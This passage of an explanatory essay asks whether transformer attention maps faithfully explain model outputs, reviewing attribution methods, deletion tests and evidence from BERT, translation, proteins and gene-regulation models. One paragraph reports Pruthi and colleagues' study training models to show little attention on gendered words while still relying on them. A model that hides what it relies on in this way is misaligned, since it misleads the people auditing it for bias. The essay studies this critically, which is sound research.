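# Can attention maps be trusted as explanations? The claim that transformers are more interpretable than other deep networks

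## How attention works and what makes an explanation faithful

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by letting each element draw information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Nearly all large language models and many image models are now transformers. As it runs, a transformer computes attention weights, numbers that set how much each element draws on each other element. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print these weights as a table or draw them as a heatmap, called an attention map. Older designs have no such table. The 2017 paper mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention.

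An attention map is easy to draw, but whether it explains an answer depends on what the weights multiply inside the network and on what we accept as an explanation.

### Inside one transformer layer

A transformer splits its input into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, or a square patch in an image. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model) that also encodes the token's position. Every layer then revises these vectors in two stages. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block works on each token separately.

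Self-attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. These numbers are the attention weights. The token then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

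Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d, so vectors with many entries produce large scores. Dividing the scores by √d keeps softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token, which would leave almost no gradient for training.

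Take the tokens *the*, *cat* and *sleeps*, with invented queries and keys of length two. The query of *sleeps* is (2, 0), and the three keys are (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41. The exponentials of these are 1, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03, so *sleeps* puts a weight of 1/22.03 = 0.045 on *the*, 0.768 on *cat* and 0.187 on itself. The same steps for the other two tokens complete the attention map:

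| Receiving token | Query | Key | Weight on *the* | Weight on *cat* | Weight on *sleeps* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.401 | 0.198 | 0.401 |
| *cat* | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.198 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| *sleeps* | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.045 | 0.768 | 0.187 |

Each row adds up to one, so a weight can grow only if at least one other weight in its row shrinks. Models that generate text also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. With the mask, the row for *the* becomes 1, 0, 0 and the row for *cat* becomes 0.330, 0.670, 0. The row for *sleeps* stays the same because no token comes after it.

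We have now computed the map without using the values. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), then *sleeps* receives 0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 2) + 0.187 × (1, 1) = (0.232, 1.723). Different values would give a different result with the same map.

A layer does all this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads that each have their own learned matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. Its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, had 6 layers, so the encoder alone produced 48 attention maps per sentence. A published heatmap may show one head or an average over many.

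*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the attention head so that its two jobs are easier to tell apart. Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and W_O the matrix that brings the head's result back to full length. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_QᵀW_K, called the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. What the head copies from there depends only on the product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i puts on token j, the head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to token i. An attention map shows the result of the QK circuit but not the OV circuit. The paper also describes a thought experiment: run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified models the paper studies, which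 have attention but no feed-forward blocks, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the patterns.

The head adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position.

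The feed-forward block then reads the residual stream one token at a time. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which in the original model means expanding 512 numbers to 2048, setting the negative ones to zero and compressing the rest back to 512. It moves nothing between tokens and so has no attention map, yet it rewrites the material that the next layer's heads will carry. (Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out partly because they had had much less success in understanding them.)

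By the second layer, the vector at *cat* also contains information from other words. In the example, it includes the value of *sleeps* with a weight of 0.401. A second-layer weight on *cat* is therefore a weight on that mixture. Methods such as attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers, try to trace the mixture back to the original words.

### Why recurrent and convolutional networks have no such table

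A recurrent network reads a sequence in order and updates a single vector, its hidden state. At step t it computes hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current word and f is a learned function, the same at every step. The first word's contribution to the state at word thirty has passed through f twenty-nine more times since step one, and each pass has mixed in a new word. One can estimate that influence afterwards, but the network itself never computes a number specific to that pair of words.

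A convolutional network computes the new vector at each position from a small window around it. With a window three tokens wide, one layer joins only immediate neighbours, and a token ten places away can affect a position only after ten layers. (If the windows have gaps in them, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance.) The window's weights can be read, but training fixes them, so they are the same for every sentence and attach to offsets such as "one place to the left", whatever word is there. A transformer computes its attention weights afresh for each input, which is why they look like a record of one particular decision.

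### Attention on top of a recurrent network

Attention is older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added it to a recurrent translation system that previously compressed every source sentence, however long, into one fixed-length vector. The encoder processes the sentence in both directions and keeps a vector hⱼ for each word. To produce output word i, the decoder scores every hⱼ against its current state, applies a softmax to get weights αᵢⱼ, and uses the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

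They also plotted the weights as an intuitive way to inspect which source words went with which translated words. The plots looked right. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the large weights followed the reversal.

This design has one attention layer and one table, whose weights apply to the outputs of a network that has already mixed information from different words. Bahdanau and colleagues state that each hⱼ contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the surroundings of word j. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that the weighted sum is fully interpretable in terms of the vectors hⱼ, but people interpret it in terms of words, even though the recurrent network may have moved information between positions.

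Much of the best-known evidence on whether attention explains anything comes from models similar to this 2014 design. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the debate has mostly featured simple text classifiers, which have a single attention layer between a bidirectional LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) and the answer. When the input is a single text, these classifiers often use a learned constant in place of a real query.

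Results on such classifiers do not automatically apply to transformers. In the classifier, everything the answer depends on passes through one weighted sum. A transformer has many attention tables, and the residual stream carries information past each one. The worry about mixing still applies, but in a transformer the earlier layers do the mixing.

### Inspectable, plausible, faithful

People use "interpretable" for several properties, and a model can have some without the others. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which means some understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without revealing the mechanism. Transparency can mean that a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, or that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. Lipton asked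 that any claim about interpretability specify which definition it uses.

Attention weights are *inspectable*, meaning that one can read and display them. Inspectability is weaker than either of Lipton's kinds of transparency, because a visible number may still have no clear meaning.

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two separate, using a hypothetical system that draws heatmaps over text. The heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with these heatmaps, because a sensible-looking one signals a correct answer, but the heatmaps would not show what the model used to reach that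 answer.

Real attention maps can mislead in a similar way. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still relying on them. In one test, a model guessed from a short biography whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, and the researchers asked people whether gender had influenced the guess. A map that shows little attention on the gendered words can lead people to answer no, even if the model used those words.

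Asking people whether an attention map looks right cannot test its faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold supposedly self-explaining designs to the same standard. Using attention as their example, they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

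Heatmaps are also limited because they give each token its own score, which assumes that tokens contribute independently. The words in "not bad" don't, and no pair of separate scores can express their combined effect.

### Measuring what influenced the output

To check an attention map for faithfulness, researchers compare it with another measure of influence. The gradient requires the least computation. If f is the model's output and xᵢ the vector of token i, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ describes how f changes when xᵢ changes a little. Bastings and Filippova distinguish the length of this gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the token, from its dot product with xᵢ, which estimates how much the token contributed. Both describe the model's behaviour only very close to one input. Suppose the output is a probability 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), and some word sets x to 1. Removing the word sets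 x to 0 and lowers the output from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.0005, so the gradient indicates almost no influence.

Leave-one-out (also called occlusion) catches this case. It removes one token, for instance by setting its vector to zero, runs the model again and records the change in output, f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0). This takes n + 1 runs for n tokens. The method fails in a different case, where words duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone is enough for a negative verdict, removing one at a time barely changes the output, so both words score near zero.

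A deletion test evaluates a whole ranking of the input's parts by importance. The tester removes the highest-ranked parts step by step and measures how fast the prediction score falls. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports a version for current language models that removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the answer changes.

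Leave-one-out and deletion tests remove parts of an input, which makes it unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may collapse because an important part is gone, or merely because the input has become strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on clean images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network had not been trained on such images.

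Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model after every round of removal. This takes more computing time, and the retrained network is no longer the one whose decisions needed explaining. The test also favours maps that highlight compact blobs, even when the blobs add no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random rectangle that covered half of each picture reduced accuracy to 28%, whereas removing the same area as scattered random pixels left it at 71%.

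The results of a deletion test also depend on what replaces the deleted parts of the input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements, including zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They proved that for a linear model, gradient × input and leave-one-out are among the optimal methods when zeros replace the deleted parts, while the gradient alone is optimal when the tester adds random noise instead. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image close to the kind of data the model was trained on, although one they designed did better. They note that transformers may ease this problem a little, because a token is a well-defined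 unit to remove.

A simple safeguard is to run the same test on maps that ignore the model. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) did this for detectors of AI-generated product photographs. Their first repaired detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no heatmap beat a random one on it. On a better detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map for edited images, and 8 did for fully generated ones. A map can therefore do poorly in a deletion test because the model barely reacts to the input, and a good result shows only that the map is better than chance. Kuturin and colleagues treat beating such controls as necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient.

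The measures also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct often amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

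If an attention map disagrees with the gradients, that alone does not show the map is unfaithful, because the gradients may be wrong. The evidence against the map is much stronger when several measures with different weaknesses all disagree with it, or when changing the attention weights directly leaves the output the same.

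## The claim that transformers are more interpretable, and the evidence offered for it

The claim began as a brief remark in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017). Vaswani and colleagues preferred self-attention to recurrent and convolutional layers for its speed, parallel computation and short paths between distant words. At the end of the section giving these reasons, they added that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models" and pointed to example maps in an appendix. The maps all come from layer 5 of the 6-layer encoder. In one, many heads at the word "making" put weight on "more difficult", which completes the phrase later in the sentence. In another, two heads at the word "its" concentrate their weight on a few words and seem to link the pronoun to what it refers to. The maps show selected heads on selected sentences, and the paper does not measure interpretability or compare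 them with a recurrent or convolutional network.

Uszkoreit (2017) went further in a blog post the same summer, *Transformer*, which compared two English sentences that differ in one word. "It" refers to an animal in the first and to a street in the second. The pronoun needs a different gender in each French translation, and the model got both right. One of the eight heads between layers 5 and 6 put more weight on "animal" in the first sentence and on "street" in the second. Uszkoreit wrote that the map "sheds some light on how the network made the decision". The pair is better evidence than a single map because the weight shifts with what "it" refers to. But the vector at "it" may already contain that information by layer 5, in which case the weights would result from the decision instead of producing it.

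In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) tested transformers against LSTMs. They chose transformers over convolutional networks partly because transformers "promise to be more interpretable than LSTMs by visualizing attention weights". Both models had to get the verb right in sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. The LSTMs were slightly but consistently more accurate. In the transformers' attention maps, some heads in the upper layers often put their largest weight on the subject, though less often the further away it was. Tran and colleagues found the exact role of attention in the various heads and layers hard to interpret. They also plotted only the cases where the model was right, so we can't tell whether those heads put their largest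 weight on the subject just as often when the model is wrong.

Applied papers now routinely repeat the claim, often in stronger words. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* repeats a proposal that vision transformers are "inherently more interpretable" than convolutional networks. The proposal is that attention explicitly captures relationships between all regions of the image and gives a direct way to understand their influence on the prediction, whereas a convolutional network builds a hierarchy of abstract local features that is hard to trace back to places in the image. The study still used eleven post-hoc explanation methods. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes attention maps as "built-in interpretability" that supports the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. It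 also likens them to the output of Grad-CAM, a heatmap method first designed for convolutional networks, which suggests that both architectures can provide similar heatmaps.

In biology, *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) contrasts transformers, which have explicit attention matrices, with Mamba, a newer design that carries a running state and has no such matrices. It then cites work that rewrites Mamba to expose implicit attention matrices, more per layer than a transformer has. In forecasting, *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025), on predicting how long machinery will last, calls interpretability a "pivotal advantage" of the Temporal Fusion Transformer. One reason it gives is that the model prioritises its input variables, which does not concern attention over the sequence. The other is that the model's attention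 focuses on critical time steps, which does.

Many people who work with transformers disagree that they are more interpretable. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) open *BERTology Meets Biology* by saying that the transformer's strong performance "comes at the cost of interpretability". *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) calls the interpretability of transformers for time series an open challenge, because attention scores do not always match meaningful dependencies in time. *PatchDecomp* (2026) describes the use of attention weights to explain forecasts as controversial. The textbook-length *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) claims only "some interpretability" and lists interpretability among the field's current limitations.

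### What the claim rests on

The most common argument for this claim is that attention weights are part of the forward computation. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* states that the weights "do not merely approximate model behavior" but are a direct product of it. This does separate an attention map from a heatmap computed afterwards. But the gates of an LSTM and the filter responses of a convolutional network are also part of the forward computation and can also be printed, so this doesn't set transformers apart from other networks. Being part of the computation also doesn't tell us what a weight represents. In that paper's clothing classifier, two convolutional blocks shrink a 28 × 28 image to a 7 × 7 grid before attention is applied, so each of the 49 positions that attention works on already summarises a neighbourhood of the image.

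Unlike other architectures, transformers compute a number for each pair of tokens. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention first seemed interpretable because its maps are explicit and resemble human reading patterns, while recurrent states are opaque. This architectural difference is real, but it is a difference in what one can display. The same paper treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that need checking by intervention.

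Path length, the number of steps between two positions in a text, can be compared across architectures. It stays at one step, O(1), for self-attention, but grows with the text's length n as O(n) for recurrence and as O(log n) for convolutions whose windows have gaps. Between the first and last words of a 1,000-word text, self-attention takes 1 step, recurrence takes 999, and such a convolution with a window of three takes about 7. Vaswani and colleagues offered these figures as a reason why transformers should learn long-range relations more easily, which is a separate matter from whether transformers are easier to explain.

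The number of routes matters for explanation, as well as the length of the shortest one. In a single-layer recurrent network that reads left to right, there is exactly one route from an early state to a later one, through every state in between. In a 6-layer transformer reading 30 words without a mask, influence can stop at any of the 30 words after each of the first five layers. That gives 30⁵, or about 24 million, routes from one given word to another, even with a single head per layer. Only six of those are a direct jump, one for each layer in which the jump could happen. A short path makes direct influence possible, and the attention map shows the weight of the jump in that layer, but the influence may have taken another route.

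The remaining arguments are weaker as comparisons with other networks. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that individual attention heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", but they did not check whether the units of recurrent or convolutional networks specialise any less. Another argument is that a transformer's computation splits into additive parts, since every layer adds its output to the residual stream. This distinguishes transformers from plain recurrent networks but not from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whose blocks also add their output to their input.

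Another argument for the interpretability of transformers is that their attention maps match what experts expect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes this argument despite warning that attention weights "are not feature importance scores", and that a large weight on one moment of a brain recording does not show that the moment caused the prediction. The review credits attention with genuine interpretability, citing a model that gave slow brain waves more weight at deeper levels of anaesthesia, as known physiology would predict. This is evidence that the map is plausible, in the sense used in the previous section. Agreement with experts would count as an argument for transformers over other networks only if somebody ran the same comparison on both. Most of the careful measurement is still about such matches, and some of them are striking.

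### Syntax and coreference in BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English, largely by having it guess hidden words. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) considered attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. They tested whether any of the 144 heads tracks grammar, although BERT's training included no grammatical labels.

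Their test needed no extra training. For a given head and word, they took the other word that received the most attention weight as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on newspaper sentences with annotated grammatical relations, trying each relation in both directions. The baseline always picked the word at the best-scoring fixed distance, for instance by always choosing the next word as the noun.

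| Relation (from → to) | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner → noun | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object → verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary → verb | 4-10 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive → noun | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition → its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject → verb | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun in a compound → main noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
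| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Each row shows the best of 288 candidates (144 heads in two directions). Picking the best inflates the scores a little, but it can hardly explain gaps of 40 points. However, for compound nouns the best head does no better than always picking the next word, and no single head is good at syntax in general.

Clark and colleagues ran a similar test for coreference, the task of linking expressions that refer to the same thing. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention scored 27%, matching the main word scored 52%, and a hand-written rule system scored 69%.

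They then trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads to find each word's grammatical parent. With the weights alone, it was right for 61% of words, only slightly better than the 58% from a network that used general-purpose word vectors and the distance between words, but no attention. Weights and word vectors together reached 77%. When the maps came from a BERT whose layers had random, untrained parameters, the classifier scored 30% even with word vectors, so the useful information in the maps comes from training.

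However, much of BERT's attention has nothing to do with grammar. In layers 6 to 10, over half of it goes to the separator, a marker that BERT's input format puts at the end of each text. By comparison, a token that occurs twice in a 128-token passage would receive about 1/64 on average. In the direct-object head, attention from words that aren't nouns goes mostly to the separator, and from layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to it barely affect BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suspect that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. They excluded the separator and the marker that opens the text when scoring the heads, but including them would have made little difference to most results.

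They wanted to find out what BERT had learned, which they distinguished from explaining its predictions. In their view, a head that tracks a relation is an important finding even if the model does not always use that head in a later task. The same distinction limits all the evidence in this section. A head may put its weight on the right verb in nearly every sentence while the answer to a question about the sentence depends on other heads or on the feed-forward blocks. To show that the model used a relation for a particular output, and did not only encode it, someone has to change the head and see whether the output changes.

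### Word alignment in translation

Attention maps first looked like explanations in translation, because people already had an idea of the right answer. A word alignment records which source word each translated word corresponds to, and human annotators have written alignments for some sentences. The maps compared with these alignments show attention from the decoder to the encoder. Recurrent and convolutional translation systems can also have such a layer, so they can be compared directly with transformers.

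Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an LSTM, a convolutional system and a transformer on the same data, covering three language pairs in both directions. They extracted alignments from each model in two ways. First, they used the usual method of reading off the attention weights, averaging all heads in the last layer for the transformer. Second, they used saliency, the dot product of gradient and word vector from the previous section, computed for the probability of one output word. Because a single gradient can mislead, they also averaged the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

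For the main test they made each model produce the human reference translation and compared its alignments with the human ones. The score is the alignment error rate, which is 0% for perfect agreement. These are averages over the six translation directions, computed from their results:

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 34.9% | 42.7% | 51.9% |
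| Saliency, single gradient | 33.0% | 48.4% | 74.6% |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 27.7% | 33.5% | 36.3% |

Averaged saliency beat attention for every architecture in every direction. Smoothing attention the same way, by adding noise to the input and averaging the weights, usually made it worse, so smoothing alone does not explain the gain. On the transformer, a single gradient (middle row) gave far worse alignments than attention, so replacing attention with gradients is bad advice without the averaging.

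Ding and colleagues also give a reason why attention cannot fully explain a model's output. Suppose the decoder is choosing between two next words that translate different source words. It computes its attention weights before it chooses, so the attention map is the same whichever word it picks. A gradient is computed for a particular output word, so it changes with the choice.

A lower error rate against human alignments makes an explanation more plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful, because the alignments describe how people match up words. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, since alignments are ambiguous and errors can come from the model as well as the method. Averaging the last layer is also only one way to read a transformer's attention, and some single head may align better. Still, anyone who cites a good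 match with human alignments as evidence for attention has to accept that saliency matches them better. Bastings and Filippova cite the result in arguing for saliency methods. They add that gradients usually take in the whole path from input to output, while an attention weight reflects a single point on it. They accept that attention's role inside a model is worth studying for its own sake.

The first row fits poorly with the claim that transformers are more interpretable. The transformer's attention weights gave the worst alignments of the three models in all six directions. On German to English they were no more spread out than those of the other two models, so the weight was often concentrated on the wrong word. With averaged saliency, the gap between the transformer and the convolutional system falls from 17 points to just under 9, which suggests that much of it came from how the models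 were read rather than from what they had learned.

### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, so two amino acids far apart in the chain can end up side by side. Biologists call such a pair a contact. Researchers have trained transformers on millions of protein sequences the way BERT was trained, by hiding amino acids and having the model predict them, without any data on shape. If attention in these models links amino acids that are in contact, the models have learned something about folding.

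Vig and colleagues examined five such models on 5,000 sequences. They counted a pair of amino acids as a contact if the two lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein and at least 6 positions apart in the chain. For each head, they measured what share of the attention weights above 0.3 connected contacts. In the best head of each model, the share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, while only 1.3% of all pairs are contacts. This share doesn't measure how many of the contacts a head finds. Some heads also concentrate on binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules. In one model, 22 heads put over half of their large weights there, against a background rate of 4.8%, but in another model the best head reached only 15.1%.

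They call their own analysis "purely associative" and do not use it to explain predictions. They also trained small classifiers to detect contacts from different parts of the model. Information about contacts built up gradually over many layers in the token vectors, but the attention weights contained it mainly in the last one or two layers, so someone reading only the earlier maps would have missed most of it.

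Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, used the match to build a practical predictor. They took all the attention maps of ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters, made each map symmetric and applied a standard correction for positions that score highly with all others. They then fitted a logistic regression to weight the attention heads, using 20 proteins with known structures, and tested it on 14,842 others.

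For a protein of L amino acids, they took the L highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart and checked how many were real contacts. For ESM-1b's maps, 41.1% were. The comparison method, Gremlin, which fits a statistical model to an alignment of evolutionarily related proteins, reached 39.3% with a carefully assembled set of related sequences and 31.3% with only the sequences ESM-1b had seen. The regression is fitted to known structures, but the contact information was already in the maps. Fitting the regression on a single protein still gave 39.2%, and the single best head, with no weighting, gave 29.3%.

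This is the most convincing match in this section, because the maps predict something measurable about the world on thousands of new cases. Model size and training matter a lot, though, since a 6-layer model from the same family reached only 13.2%. Rao and colleagues give an architectural reason for the result, which is that a transformer builds a map of all pairs of positions, while LSTMs and convolutional networks do not. Their main comparison includes no LSTM or convolutional language model, so it doesn't show whether the same contacts could be extracted from those by other means. It also doesn't show whether ESM-1b relies on these heads when it predicts a particular hidden amino acid.

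### Gene regulation in single-cell models

Some genes regulate others by switching them on or off, and finding out which ones do is slow laboratory work. Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT are transformers that treat the genes of one cell as tokens. Many biologists read a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. The survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* presents this as a strength. For example, it reports that the most connected genes in a network extracted from one model's attention are likely cancer markers, and takes this as support for the model's interpretability.

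In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested attention weights against experiments in which researchers had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. The score is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. For 280 silenced genes in a leukaemia cell line, attention weights from a layer chosen in advance scored 0.704, and plain correlation between the activity of the silenced gene and that of the gene being ranked scored 0.703.

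A comparison that doesn't use gene pairs is more damaging. Kendiukhov ranked genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, ignoring which gene had been silenced, and this scored 0.881. Some genes change more easily than others. A model that combined three such simple properties scored 0.895, and adding the attention weights changed the result by −0.0004. In a second cell type, from the retina, attention clearly beat correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but variation alone scored 0.866, and adding attention to the simple properties again contributed practically nothing.

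The maps match known biology to some extent. In Geneformer, attention in the early layers agrees with a database of protein interactions, and attention in the late layers agrees with a database of known regulatory links (a score of 0.75 in layer 15). It is less clear how much of the second match is a by-product of how active the genes are. In one analysis, about three quarters of the match disappears after adjusting for gene activity, but elsewhere the same paper reports that 97% survives.

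Kendiukhov also switched off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads that best matched the regulatory database. The score fell from 0.704 to 0.701, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads play no causal role in predicting the effects of silencing a gene.

I would not lean on that test as much as on the simple baselines.

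Switching off those heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as switching off random heads did, so they clearly matter for something. When Kendiukhov disabled all of layer 14, or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, the score stayed at exactly 0.704. The score would also stay the same if it came from the attention weights in layer 13, since Geneformer computes those before any of the disabled parts run. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the tests have no positive control, so nobody has shown that they would detect real regulation in the attention weights if it were there.

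## Tests that change the attention weights

The matches with grammar, human alignments and protein contacts do not show whether a model relies on its attention weights for a particular answer. Several groups tested this in 2019 by changing the attention weights in trained models, mostly recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. They disagreed about what the results meant, and papers on transformers still cite both sides.

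### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. They tested both expectations on ten datasets, mainly using a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. The tasks were classifying news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment, predicting diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

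For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. The average τ ranged from −0.02 on one of the question-answering tasks to 0.49 on tweets about drug side effects, and was just over 0.4 on IMDB film reviews. Comparing attention with leave-one-out rankings gave similar averages (−0.01 to 0.47). The leave-one-out and gradient rankings agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either.

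When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the averages for gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This encoder was about as accurate as the LSTM at classification, though much worse at answering questions. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the LSTM, which had already mixed information between words by the time the attention layer weighted them. (They computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients leave out any influence a word has by changing where the model attends.)

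"Attention is not Explanation" also tested the effect of shuffling the weights. For each text, it kept the LSTM's vectors fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded how much the prediction changed each time. If a prediction depends on the word with most of the weight, moving that weight to another word should change the prediction. In many texts, the median change was small even when a single word had most of the weight.

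They also used an optimiser to search, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for two sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The divergence often came close to that maximum.

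Jain and Wallace give the example of a review that calls a film a "waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlights "waste". The search found weights that highlight other words, mainly "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace conclude that the heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading, because weights that highlight "was" give the same prediction.

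This example shows that we cannot tell from the attention map alone which words the verdict came from. The LSTM processes the review in both directions, so its vector at "was" may already contain the verdict on the whole film, and an attention layer that draws on that vector will get the verdict from there. The example therefore doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant. Different weights can also give the same output for purely algebraic reasons, which the next section explains.

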